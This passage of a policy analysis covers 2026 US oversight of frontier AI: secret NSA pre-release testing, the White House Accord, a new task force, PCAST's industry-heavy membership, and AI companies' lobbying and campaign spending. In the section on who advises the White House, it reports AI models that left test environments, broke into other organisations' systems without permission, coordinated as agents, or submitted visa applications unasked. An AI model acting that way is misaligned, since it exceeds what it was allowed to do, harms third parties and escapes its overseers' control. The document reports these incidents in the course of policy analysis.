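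On 30 October the government withheld another 30 records in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the accompanying list, which shows that the framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Officials cited the exemption for classified information as one of the grounds for withholding the framework. Either the document contains some classified passages or the official's remark in August was misleading.

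What outsiders know of the contents comes from leaks. People briefed on the meetings gave these details to Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- A covered model is "closed-source", meaning that the developer keeps the weights to itself. It must also have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but the framework defines neither condition clearly.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.
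- The government keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits who can use it and logs their access.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release.

Officials learn more about what the public will get by testing a nearly finished model, since a developer can change a model a great deal in its last months of development. But testing this late leaves the developer little time to fix whatever the testers find.

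Excluding open models, whose weights anyone can download, is harder to justify on security grounds. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, and a model's ability to break into a network does not depend on who may copy it. Testing before release matters more for open models because nobody can recall them, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model or improve its safeguards after release.

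There are some practical reasons for leaving open models out. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) notes that these models did not yet match the best closed American ones. Many also come from Chinese developers, who would be very unlikely to send them to the NSA in advance, and the agency can test any open model once it is public. These reasons explain why the programme might start with closed models, but not why it would leave out a powerful open model from an American company. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported in August that the administration was considering extending the programme to open models.

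Secrecy may also keep companies out of the programme. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that firms that had missed the briefing would know too little about the programme to volunteer. Others see an advantage for the large companies that have read the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. The advantage is limited for now because the leaked definition covers only the most advanced closed models, which few companies have. It would grow if officials extended the framework to companies that had no part in shaping it.

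### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. If the benchmark gave most weight to flaws in software that hardly anyone still uses, a dangerous model could score low on it. No result would reveal the error to the director, and nobody outside would know enough to point it out.

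The NSA also has its own interests. It breaks into foreign computer systems, so a model that is good at hacking is useful to it as well as dangerous. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. In August a senior NSA official said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). A low threshold would give the agency access to more models. There is no evidence that the director chose the threshold for this reason, but the public has no way to rule it out.

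Defenders of the arrangement can point out that few other organisations know as much as the NSA about how states attack networks, and that much of what it knows is secret. Even critics accept part of this case. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges that a public benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. Tillipman expects that developers would quickly learn to game a public benchmark. A secret threshold is also harder for companies to lobby against, because they don't know what it is.

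These replies justify hiding the test questions and methods of attack, but not keeping secret which kinds of ability trigger a review, or letting only one agency check the result. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) draws a comparison with export controls. For decades the government published technical limits, such as encryption key length, so exporters could tell whether the rules applied to them, but kept its own assessment methods classified.

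The comparison is useful but imperfect, because hacking ability has no measure as simple as the length of an encryption key. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but De Mooy points out that a developer can keep it below a limit, or make a model more capable with further training that takes little computing. Developers could therefore use a public limit to know when to expect a review, but officials would still need the secret test to judge a model.

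A second opinion could also be kept secret, because other government bodies have staff with security clearances, and so do the federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as outside assessors. The officials the director must consult could already provide some of this scrutiny, but the director can ignore their advice. Tillipman would go further and make CAISI responsible for the public standard, with the NSA contributing its intelligence in a secret annex. Her plan would need Congress to give CAISI more money and a firmer legal basis.

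### Nobody has published criteria for trusted partners

The order states that early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but it does not explain who qualifies. In August, De Mooy put the number of organisations with early access at roughly 100 and found no published criteria for choosing them. It was also unclear whether foreign governments could take part.

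Early access has commercial as well as defensive value. A software company that gets a model before its competitors can build products on it first, and Ropes & Gray expects that the programme may in effect divide companies into tiers. The choice of who gets early access could also be political. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gives a hypothetical example in which the administration secretly gives a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. No published rule would prevent this.

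Keeping the partners' names secret is defensible, because a public list would help attackers work out which hospitals or banks had not yet had a chance to repair their systems. But the government could publish its criteria without naming the partners. It could announce, for example, that it admits companies whose failure would cut off power or water to a certain number of people.

Before the order, Anthropic had voluntarily shared a preview of Mythos with about 150 organisations. A company that chooses such partners without the government may favour its best customers. If an official also has a say, the official could insist on a rural hospital that spends little on AI, and the company could resist a request to admit a politician's friends. But each side can check the other only where they want different things, and both may be comfortable with large, well-known firms that buy from the company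 and sell to the government.

### How a voluntary programme could become compulsory

Tillipman's own objection is that the government can use its purchasing to make the programme compulsory without a licence. Most agencies that buy AI have neither the experts nor the secret intelligence to judge a model's hacking ability, so they will tend to rely on a central assessment. An agency might at first give bidders extra credit if their model had gone through the programme, and later make this a requirement. Contractors that build products on other companies' models would then ask those companies to take part, putting pressure even on developers with no government contracts of their own.

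FedRAMP, a programme for checking the security of cloud computing services, followed a similar path. It began as guidance to federal agencies and soon became a practical requirement for selling them cloud services. Congress later wrote it into law.

The companies' response to the order fits this account, but also fits others. OpenAI promised within days to provide early access, and Anthropic called the order "an important step". Both companies could expect to help write the terms and had reason to avoid compulsory rules. Tillipman thinks they also had an earlier dispute in mind. After Anthropic and the government disagreed over a contract, officials labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered agencies to stop using its technology. A court temporarily blocked both measures.

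One good reply is that Tillipman was describing in June what could happen, and contractors do not always give way. Their resistance narrowed a Pentagon programme for checking suppliers' cybersecurity and delayed it for years. Another is that a government that buys a powerful model ought to know what the model can do, and requiring a test is an ordinary condition of sale. Tillipman agrees that agencies need a central assessment but objects that this one rests on a secret standard. A company that loses a contract can challenge the published terms of the competition but may be unable to challenge the benchmark behind them.

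The government also has faster ways to apply pressure. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company had to withdraw them from public use. De Mooy puts the shutdown at 19 days. The order's statement about licences did not prevent this, because it limits only the section on frontier models, not the government's other powers.

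Two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. By 8 July the administration had agreed to a broad release. The Center for American Progress calls the resulting system "voluntary" in name only, though it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Both episodes happened before officials had finished the framework, and clearer terms might make such improvised decisions rarer. But a developer thinking of refusing early access now has to consider that the government can take a model off the market by other means.

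## Who advises the White House on AI risks?

The June order gave the NSA the job of judging how well a model can hack. In autumn 2026 the White House took up the wider question of which AI dangers the government should deal with and how. It sought advice from a panel made up almost entirely of technology executives.

Several incidents with AI agents preceded this. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that by September Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had also gone outside their tests, according to the same article. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that OpenAI had also described how autonomous agents coordinated during an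 incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

### The Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of text. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign.

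Under the Accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. The hazards named are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that break into systems unasked.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
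3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Suppose a model under test gets onto the internet and copies a supplier's customer records. The monitoring should raise an alarm. If it doesn't, the internal team should find out why, and the auditor should notice if that team is incompetent. The directors hear from all of them, so no single manager can easily hide the incident.

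This is a sensible design, and banks organise their controls in much the same way. But a bank also has a government supervisor who can inspect the controls and fine the bank. The Accord's layers end at the company's own board, and the company chooses and pays the auditor. None of the four layers reports the stolen records to the government or the supplier.

The Accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The Accord mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes how differently people read that passage. Amodei stressed that the pact was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

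The companies that signed the Accord agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. Auditors need a standard to judge against, so if the signatories write it, they in effect decide what an audit can find. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust also require the involvement of the government and other major stakeholders. The Accord falls well short of a self-regulatory organisation, which would have enforceable rules and usually a government supervisor.

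### A task force without powers of its own

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others. Newsday's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) lists its leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it and once headed the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator;
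- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office and a former managing partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the four leaders comes from the cybersecurity agency CISA or from CAISSI, whose reporting line to the White House is in dispute. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) found CISA "nowhere to be seen" in the project, though the June order had given the agency a part in designing the hacking benchmark.

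The task force has aims beyond looking for dangers. Trump's announcement put American leadership in AI first and the protection of Americans' interests second. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, lists preventing overregulation among the task force's aims. An adviser who concluded that developers need compulsory testing would therefore run up against one of those aims. The aim comes from the president, and no company had to lobby the task force to adopt it.

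On 15 October the task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day work period ending on 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the leaders divided the tasks. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the Accord. Michael is building a system through which developers will warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This would supply some of the outside reporting that the Accord lacks. According to the White House, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

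That week the leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility." The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so it cannot demand documents or impose fines. It is unclear what else the leaders could do to a company that ignored them.

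Its members' agencies can do more. Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force was concentrating on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Ferguson's commission, for example, can take action against a company that deceives consumers, and it has often treated a broken privacy promise as deception. A company that told customers it followed the Accord and then skipped the audit might face a similar case. The commission would have to show that the promise was definite enough to mislead people, which would be hard with a one-page text. The Pentagon can also refuse to buy from a supplier it distrusts. Officials could therefore penalize a company for breaking a pledge that has no penalties of its own, but they would decide which company to pursue, without a published rule for when to act.

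### The risk report and its three areas

At the same meeting the task force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from PCAST, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, gives the three areas it is to cover:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection;
- biosecurity and dual-use applications;
- model control and accountability.

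The last of these is the most loosely defined. It presumably includes the summer's incidents, in which models did things nobody had asked them to do, and who is responsible for the results. It could also cover who may hold a model's weights, or who pays when an agent causes damage.

Formally, the task force's officials chose the areas, but it is not publicly known who proposed them, who drafted the charter, or whether any company saw the list beforehand.

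The list closely resembles the Accord. Both cover hacking, biological threats and models that act without being asked. The resemblance is only weak evidence that the signatories wrote the government's agenda, because Biden, a very different president, had named almost the same dangers in his 2023 order, and security specialists outside the industry have long worried about them too.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's 2025 list of "demonstrable risks" included no example of model control, but the subject has since returned to the agenda. The simplest explanation is that the summer's incidents demonstrated the danger. If so, officials responded to evidence, as they should, but that evidence came from the companies' own disclosures. Had Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI kept the incidents to themselves, officials would have had less reason to restore the subject.

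PCAST also has wide discretion within the three areas. Each includes some remedies that would require AI developers to spend money or time and others that would place the burden on someone else. These are invented examples of what the report might recommend.

| Area | A remedy that burdens AI developers | A remedy that burdens others |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and infrastructure | Delay a model until hospitals and power companies have repaired their systems | Require hospitals and power companies to make repairs faster |
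| Biosecurity and dual-use applications | Remove dangerous biological material from training data | Require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers |
| Model control and accountability | Give outside inspectors the power to halt a model | Require businesses that use agents to supervise them more closely |

Any of these might be good advice, and a careful report could recommend several together. A panel that always preferred the options in the right-hand column would help AI developers without denying any of the dangers. Readers could detect this bias only by checking whether the panel had considered the options in the other column and explained why it rejected them.

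### Thirteen members and one university researcher

PCAST has existed in various forms for decades and advises presidents on subjects as varied as nutrition research and supercomputers. Trump re-established it by order in January 2025 and named the new council's first 13 members on 25 March 2026. The table sorts the members listed in the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) by their connection to frontier AI.

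| Connection to frontier AI | Members |
|---|---|
| Builds frontier models | Sergey Brin (co-founder of Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) |
| Supplies chips, servers or computing | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Dell (Dell Technologies), Larry Ellison and Safra Catz (both Oracle) |
| Invests in developers | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz) |
| Develops nuclear power, which data centres may buy | Jacob DeWitte (Oklo), Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) |
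| Other technology businesses | David Friedberg (agricultural technology), Fred Ehrsam (cryptocurrency and neurotechnology) |
| University research | John Martinis (quantum physicist and Nobel laureate) |

Twelve of the 13 members are executives, founders or investors, and one is a university researcher. Eight have a direct business interest in frontier AI. The co-chairs are Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sacks, whose phone call reportedly helped stop the signing of the draft AI order in May.

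Past councils usually had more academics. Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* counted 19 academic researchers among the 28 members of President Biden's council, and at least ten on every PCAST since 2001 except Trump's two councils. Trump's first council was still much more academic than his second. According to Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, eight of the 15 people who served on the first council were university scientists. Only two of its industry members were chief executives; the others ran research or technology departments.

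The balance could shift, because Trump's order allows up to 24 members and the White House promised in March to appoint more. When Trump named the first members of his earlier council in 2019, John Holdren, who had been President Obama's science adviser, complained that they included very few academics and nobody from civil society, Showstack reported in the science magazine Eos. Later appointments added more academics. The current council's first 13 members may therefore not be representative of the group that eventually approves a risk report.

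### The case for executives, and the case against

Kenny Evans, a specialist in science policy at Rice University, told Scientific American that PCAST's membership has historically reflected the president's priorities. This president's priorities include AI, quantum computing and nuclear power, and the council's members are mostly people who have built or run large technology companies. They know what a new data centre costs, how quickly a firm can change a product and which proposed rules would be impossible to follow, whereas an academic panel might recommend a safeguard that no company could operate.

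Executives can also commit their companies. The task force cannot compel anyone, so it needs agreement from the people who make the decisions, and a chief executive's support is more useful to it than a professor's. If Zuckerberg helps write a recommendation, it would be hard for him to say later that Meta finds it unworkable.

These two arguments support appointing different people, though. The person who knows most about how a model got out of its test environment is likely to be an engineer or a head of research, the sort of person earlier presidents appointed from industry. Chief executives are better at making commitments than at explaining failures, but the government can get commitments without making anyone an adviser, as it did with the Accord two weeks earlier.

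The main objection is that several members would be judging their own products. Zuckerberg and Huang signed the Accord in September, and a report on model control has to cover whether controls like those they had just promised are enough. Huang and Su sell chips to frontier developers, so any advice that slowed the training of new models would reduce their sales. Members could be biased without acting in bad faith, because people who have spent years and billions of dollars on a technology tend to believe that its problems are manageable.

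The co-chairs' descriptions of the council's purpose add to the worry. Sacks wrote that its recommendations would ensure that "America leads—and wins—in artificial intelligence and other cutting-edge technologies". Kratsios mentioned challenges as well as opportunities, but also listed American leadership among the aims. A promoter can assess risk honestly, as aircraft manufacturers do when they test a wing, but a separate authority has to certify the manufacturers' results.

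The members' interests also conflict with one another. Google, Meta and Nvidia, which signed the Accord, each have a founder or chief executive on the council. Anthropic and OpenAI have no one on it, although their models were involved in the summer's incidents. The council could therefore be too harsh on some developers as well as too kind to the industry. Recommending rules that suit Google and Meta but hurt their absent competitors would also be a failure of independence.

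Another problem is the council's limited expertise in biology. When the list came out, months before anyone asked the council to write about biosecurity, Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained that it included "not a single biologist". Friedberg and Ehrsam have run businesses related to biology, but that is very different from knowing how someone might grow and spread a pathogen. This gap weakens the argument from knowledge, at least for one of the report's three areas.

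The council's members may not write much of the report. Subcommittees do most of PCAST's work, and staff from the Science and Technology Policy Institute largely prepare its reports, according to Scientific American. The institute is a federally funded research centre, a non-profit that works for the government under rules restricting outside business. Its analysts can consult biologists and read the research. This protects the report against ignorance more than against bias, because the council's members decide which draft to approve and which recommendations to drop.

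### What the law requires of outside advisers

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 because it feared that private interests were using government advisory panels to promote their own concerns out of public sight. The act applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses a group to get collective advice and at least one member is not a regular federal employee. It therefore covers PCAST but apparently not the task force, because the task force's known members are all federal officials. The task force can also meet companies one at a time without triggering the act.

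The act's most direct protection against capture is its requirement that a committee's membership be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work the committee has to do. The government must also take steps to stop special interests, or the official who appoints the members, from inappropriately influencing the advice. Under a similar requirement in Trump's order, quoted in AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026), members "shall have diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation".

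Twelve business figures and one professor do not seem a balanced group for a report on the risks of the businesses' products. The government could reply that PCAST advises on all of science and technology, and that members from chips, fusion, farming and cryptocurrency are diverse enough for that. This defence becomes easier to make as the committee's job gets broader.

Judges have disagreed about whether they can enforce balance, since the act does not define it, but at least one judge has enforced it. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, sued over a presidential commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. Judge John Bates ruled that the commission broke the act. The commission had nearly finished by then, and the court allowed its report to come out with a notice about the violation. A court might view an AI report written almost entirely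 by the AI industry the same way, though PCAST's case is less extreme because its members include one academic and people from several unrelated businesses.

The act's other main protection is openness. A committee must normally let the public attend its meetings, accept written statements, keep minutes, make its papers available and announce meetings in advance in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. For example, PCAST's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that Biden's council discussed its report on AI in research, and considered whether to approve it, in a livestreamed session on 23 April 2024.

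Another government panel, the National AI Advisory Committee, published the names of those who briefed it, so anybody could see that it had heard opposing interests. The committee's page, *National AI Advisory Committee*, lists briefers on one day in June 2023 who included the software industry's lobby, an alliance of copyright owners and Creative Commons, which campaigns for the free sharing of works. A similar list for the new risk report would show whether PCAST had consulted hospitals, biologists and critics of the industry or only people its members already knew.

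The act leaves several gaps that matter for this report:

- Officials can close a meeting to protect national security or trade secrets. Two of the three areas, hacking and biological weapons, give them good reasons to do so.
- A subcommittee that reports to the full committee generally need not meet in public. An audience may see the council vote on a finished draft but not the argument over what went into it.
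- For most committees, a government official must approve each meeting's agenda. Presidential committees such as PCAST are exempt.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires the president to respond to public reports from presidential advisory committees. Within a year of receiving one, he must tell Congress what he will do about it or why he will do nothing. This requirement does not ensure that the committee's advice is good.

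### Conflict-of-interest rules and waivers

A separate criminal law bars special government employees from taking part in a "particular matter" that would affect their own finances or their employer's. These are people who work for the government for no more than 130 days a year. Outside experts on advisory committees usually have this status, and members of earlier PCASTs did. Special government employees disclose their finances to ethics officials but usually not to the public.

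The conflict rules apply only to a "particular matter," such as a contract with Oracle. A rule aimed at a small, identifiable group of companies could also count, but broad advice that affects a large and varied part of society does not. A general survey of AI dangers would probably fall outside the law, but a recommendation that the six or so frontier developers admit outside inspectors might fall within it. The rules might therefore start to apply just as the advice becomes specific enough to be useful.

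Even then a member might not have to withdraw. Ethics regulations let a committee member advise on a matter that affects a whole industry if the conflict comes only from the member's job and the employer has no special stake. This exemption doesn't cover large shareholdings, so Huang and Zuckerberg, whose fortunes are mostly in their own companies' shares, would need a waiver.

The official responsible for appointing a member can grant a waiver by certifying in writing that the government's need for the person outweighs the potential conflict. The public can request a copy of the waiver. The test makes sense for a rare specialist, such as one of the few people who understand a particular virus. It is harder to meet when the government could instead ask a retired engineer or a university researcher with no shares in the company. But the official who weighs the need usually belongs to the administration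 that wanted the member appointed.

### Two earlier panels with AI executives

The Homeland Security Department formed an AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024 to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure. Thirteen of its 22 members were company executives, among them Amodei, Huang, Pichai, Su and Sam Altman of OpenAI. But some ran an airline, an oil company or a defence contractor. These companies buy AI and would suffer from an attack, so their executives had reason to ask hard questions of the firms that build it. The other members included civil rights leaders, researchers, a governor and a mayor. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the homeland security secretary, deliberately left out social media companies, so Zuckerberg had no seat.

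In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, that set out voluntary responsibilities for cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. The board had no power to make binding rules. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including those on the board.

The board was not very open either. The secretary of homeland security has a special power to exempt advisory committees from the 1972 act. A government can provide one of these protections, balance or openness, without the other.

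The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence is a closer parallel to PCAST. Congress created it in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it until it closed in 2021. The 15 commissioners included Catz, who is now on PCAST, and senior figures from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with former officials and scientists. In its final report, the commission warned that the United States was unprepared to compete with China in AI and urged the government to raise non-military spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026.

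Technology companies stood to gain from that spending, and CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups during his chairmanship without public disclosure. Readers of the commission's report therefore could not take his interests into account. His investments may not have shaped the advice, and the advice may still have been right. Many defence officials with no shares in AI companies held the same view of China.

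The commission at first worked in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued in September 2019 to obtain its records and open its meetings. The government argued that the openness laws did not apply. Judge Trevor McFadden ruled in December 2019 that the commission was subject to the Freedom of Information Act, and in June 2020 that it was also subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The commission then held public meetings, but it had already sent Congress its first recommendations.

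The ruling on open meetings came about eight months after the group sued, and the task force has less than half that time for all its work. If PCAST prepared its risk report in private and someone sued, a ruling at that pace would come months after the task force had made its recommendations to the president.

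## How can companies steer what governments look at?

PCAST's membership is public, but companies also have less visible ways to influence which dangers officials examine. They can lobby, fund election campaigns and researchers, hire former officials, withhold information about their models, and publish safety policies whose categories officials later borrow. Most of this is legal, and some of it helps, because officials who never spoke to developers would design poor tests.

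### What 17 interviews found

Few researchers have studied these channels in AI. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is based on 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February of that year. The interviews were with one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and other researchers, six people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four staff of European and British think tanks. The researchers did not approach anyone who was then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

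They showed the experts a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Deference to the status of executives and engineers | 7 |
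| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

The experts said companies set the agenda by holding workshops where they tell officials what the main harms are, and by warning that regulation would lose the United States a race with China. One AI ethics researcher complained that developers keep attention on the text and images their models produce, and away from uses by the police and the military. A former congressional staffer thought companies liked to argue over technical details because they always have more data, and compared arguing with them to disputing the military's own statistics with the military.

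Most of the interviewees did not think that American AI policy had already been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn readers not to conclude from their work that it has been.

The interviews are useful because so much lobbying happens in private, but they measure opinion. The sample was small and not random, and the experts chose from a list that already included agenda-setting. The fact that experts named a channel in fifteen interviews is evidence of widespread worry about it, but much weaker evidence that the channel changed a decision, since people who attend the same events and read the same articles can share a mistaken impression. The interviews also took place months before the US AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements, so they cannot show whether companies influenced those tests.

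Another group of researchers looked for capture in 100 news stories published around four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025. They found 249 cases that fitted patterns of capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. One of the most common patterns was "narrative capture", in which companies promote a story about regulation that suits them.

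That total depends heavily on judgement. Two people labelled each story separately, then settled their differences by discussion. Before the discussion, their labels matched exactly for only 21 stories and had no overlap for 35. A quarter of the stories also came from a collection that experts compiled while discussing regulatory capture. The study is a good catalogue of methods, but not a reliable measure of how often companies use them.

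### Lobbying

Companies that lobby the US federal government have to disclose their spending every quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia in the second quarter.

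The older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's spending for the third quarter. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, Digi.no's Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, covers four other companies in the first half of the year.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying | Source |
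|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July to September | about $7.5 million | POGO |
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million | Gold |
| Google | January to June | about $6.5 million | Digi.no |
| Microsoft | January to June | about $5 million | Digi.no |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million | Digi.no |
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million | Digi.no |

Meta spent slightly more in three months than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in six. But Anthropic nearly tripled its spending and OpenAI nearly doubled it, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years.

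These sums cover everything a company lobbies about, including data centres, so they do not show how much went on lobbying about model testing. Spending also does not track influence very closely. For example, the phone calls that reportedly stopped Trump from signing the draft AI order in May would have cost almost nothing.

### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors also paid for campaigns in the November 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. These committees spent $79 million across 68 seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a larger figure of $250 million, but this includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry. Campaign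 Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million, but this measures donations to AI-linked political groups rather than the groups' spending on races.

The money came from two networks that want different rules. Leading the Future favours light regulation and a single national law overriding state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI is another of its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a non-profit linked to the network, on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

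Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican in South Carolina, who also lost. By October, Sam Altman of OpenAI was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

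Money can influence politicians even when it doesn't win elections, if politicians fear becoming the next target. One expert interviewed in 2024 recalled that when Andreessen Horowitz announced it would support candidates who shared its views and oppose those who did not, many elected officials took this as a warning against any regulation of general-purpose AI. The losses in November may have made such warnings less frightening, an argument White makes about the cryptocurrency committees, which had used the same strategy on a larger scale.

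All this spending was aimed at Congress, which has left most decisions about testing dangerous models to the president and his agencies. Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry bought influence in the executive branch too, because AI companies gave millions of dollars to Trump's inauguration and then got policies they liked. The order of events is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that Trump and his advisers already preferred light regulation and the companies were paying for goodwill.

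### Staff who change sides

Two cases from the 2024 interviews show why people worry about officials moving between government and the technology industry. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left to become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum in 2023. In France, Cédric O, a former senior official known as a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

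People also move the other way, as Scott Kupor of the White House task force did when he left Andreessen Horowitz for the government.

None of this proves that anyone favoured a past or future employer. The experts disagreed about the revolving door, and some did not think it was a major problem in AI yet. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few people understood the technology and most of those who did had ties to the industry. A government would have trouble staffing a testing centre without hiring such people, but if it hires them freely, its testers may share the industry's assumptions about which dangers are worth testing for.

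### The dispute over paid fellows

Outsiders also pay some people who work on AI policy in government. Bordelon (2023) reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that the foundation Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to the article, the network was pushing the risk of an AI apocalypse to the top of the agenda, which might crowd out other worries and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the article for Fortune, called this influence covert.

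Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find placements for a year or two. Open Philanthropy provided Horizon's first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy had also been an early backer of OpenAI.

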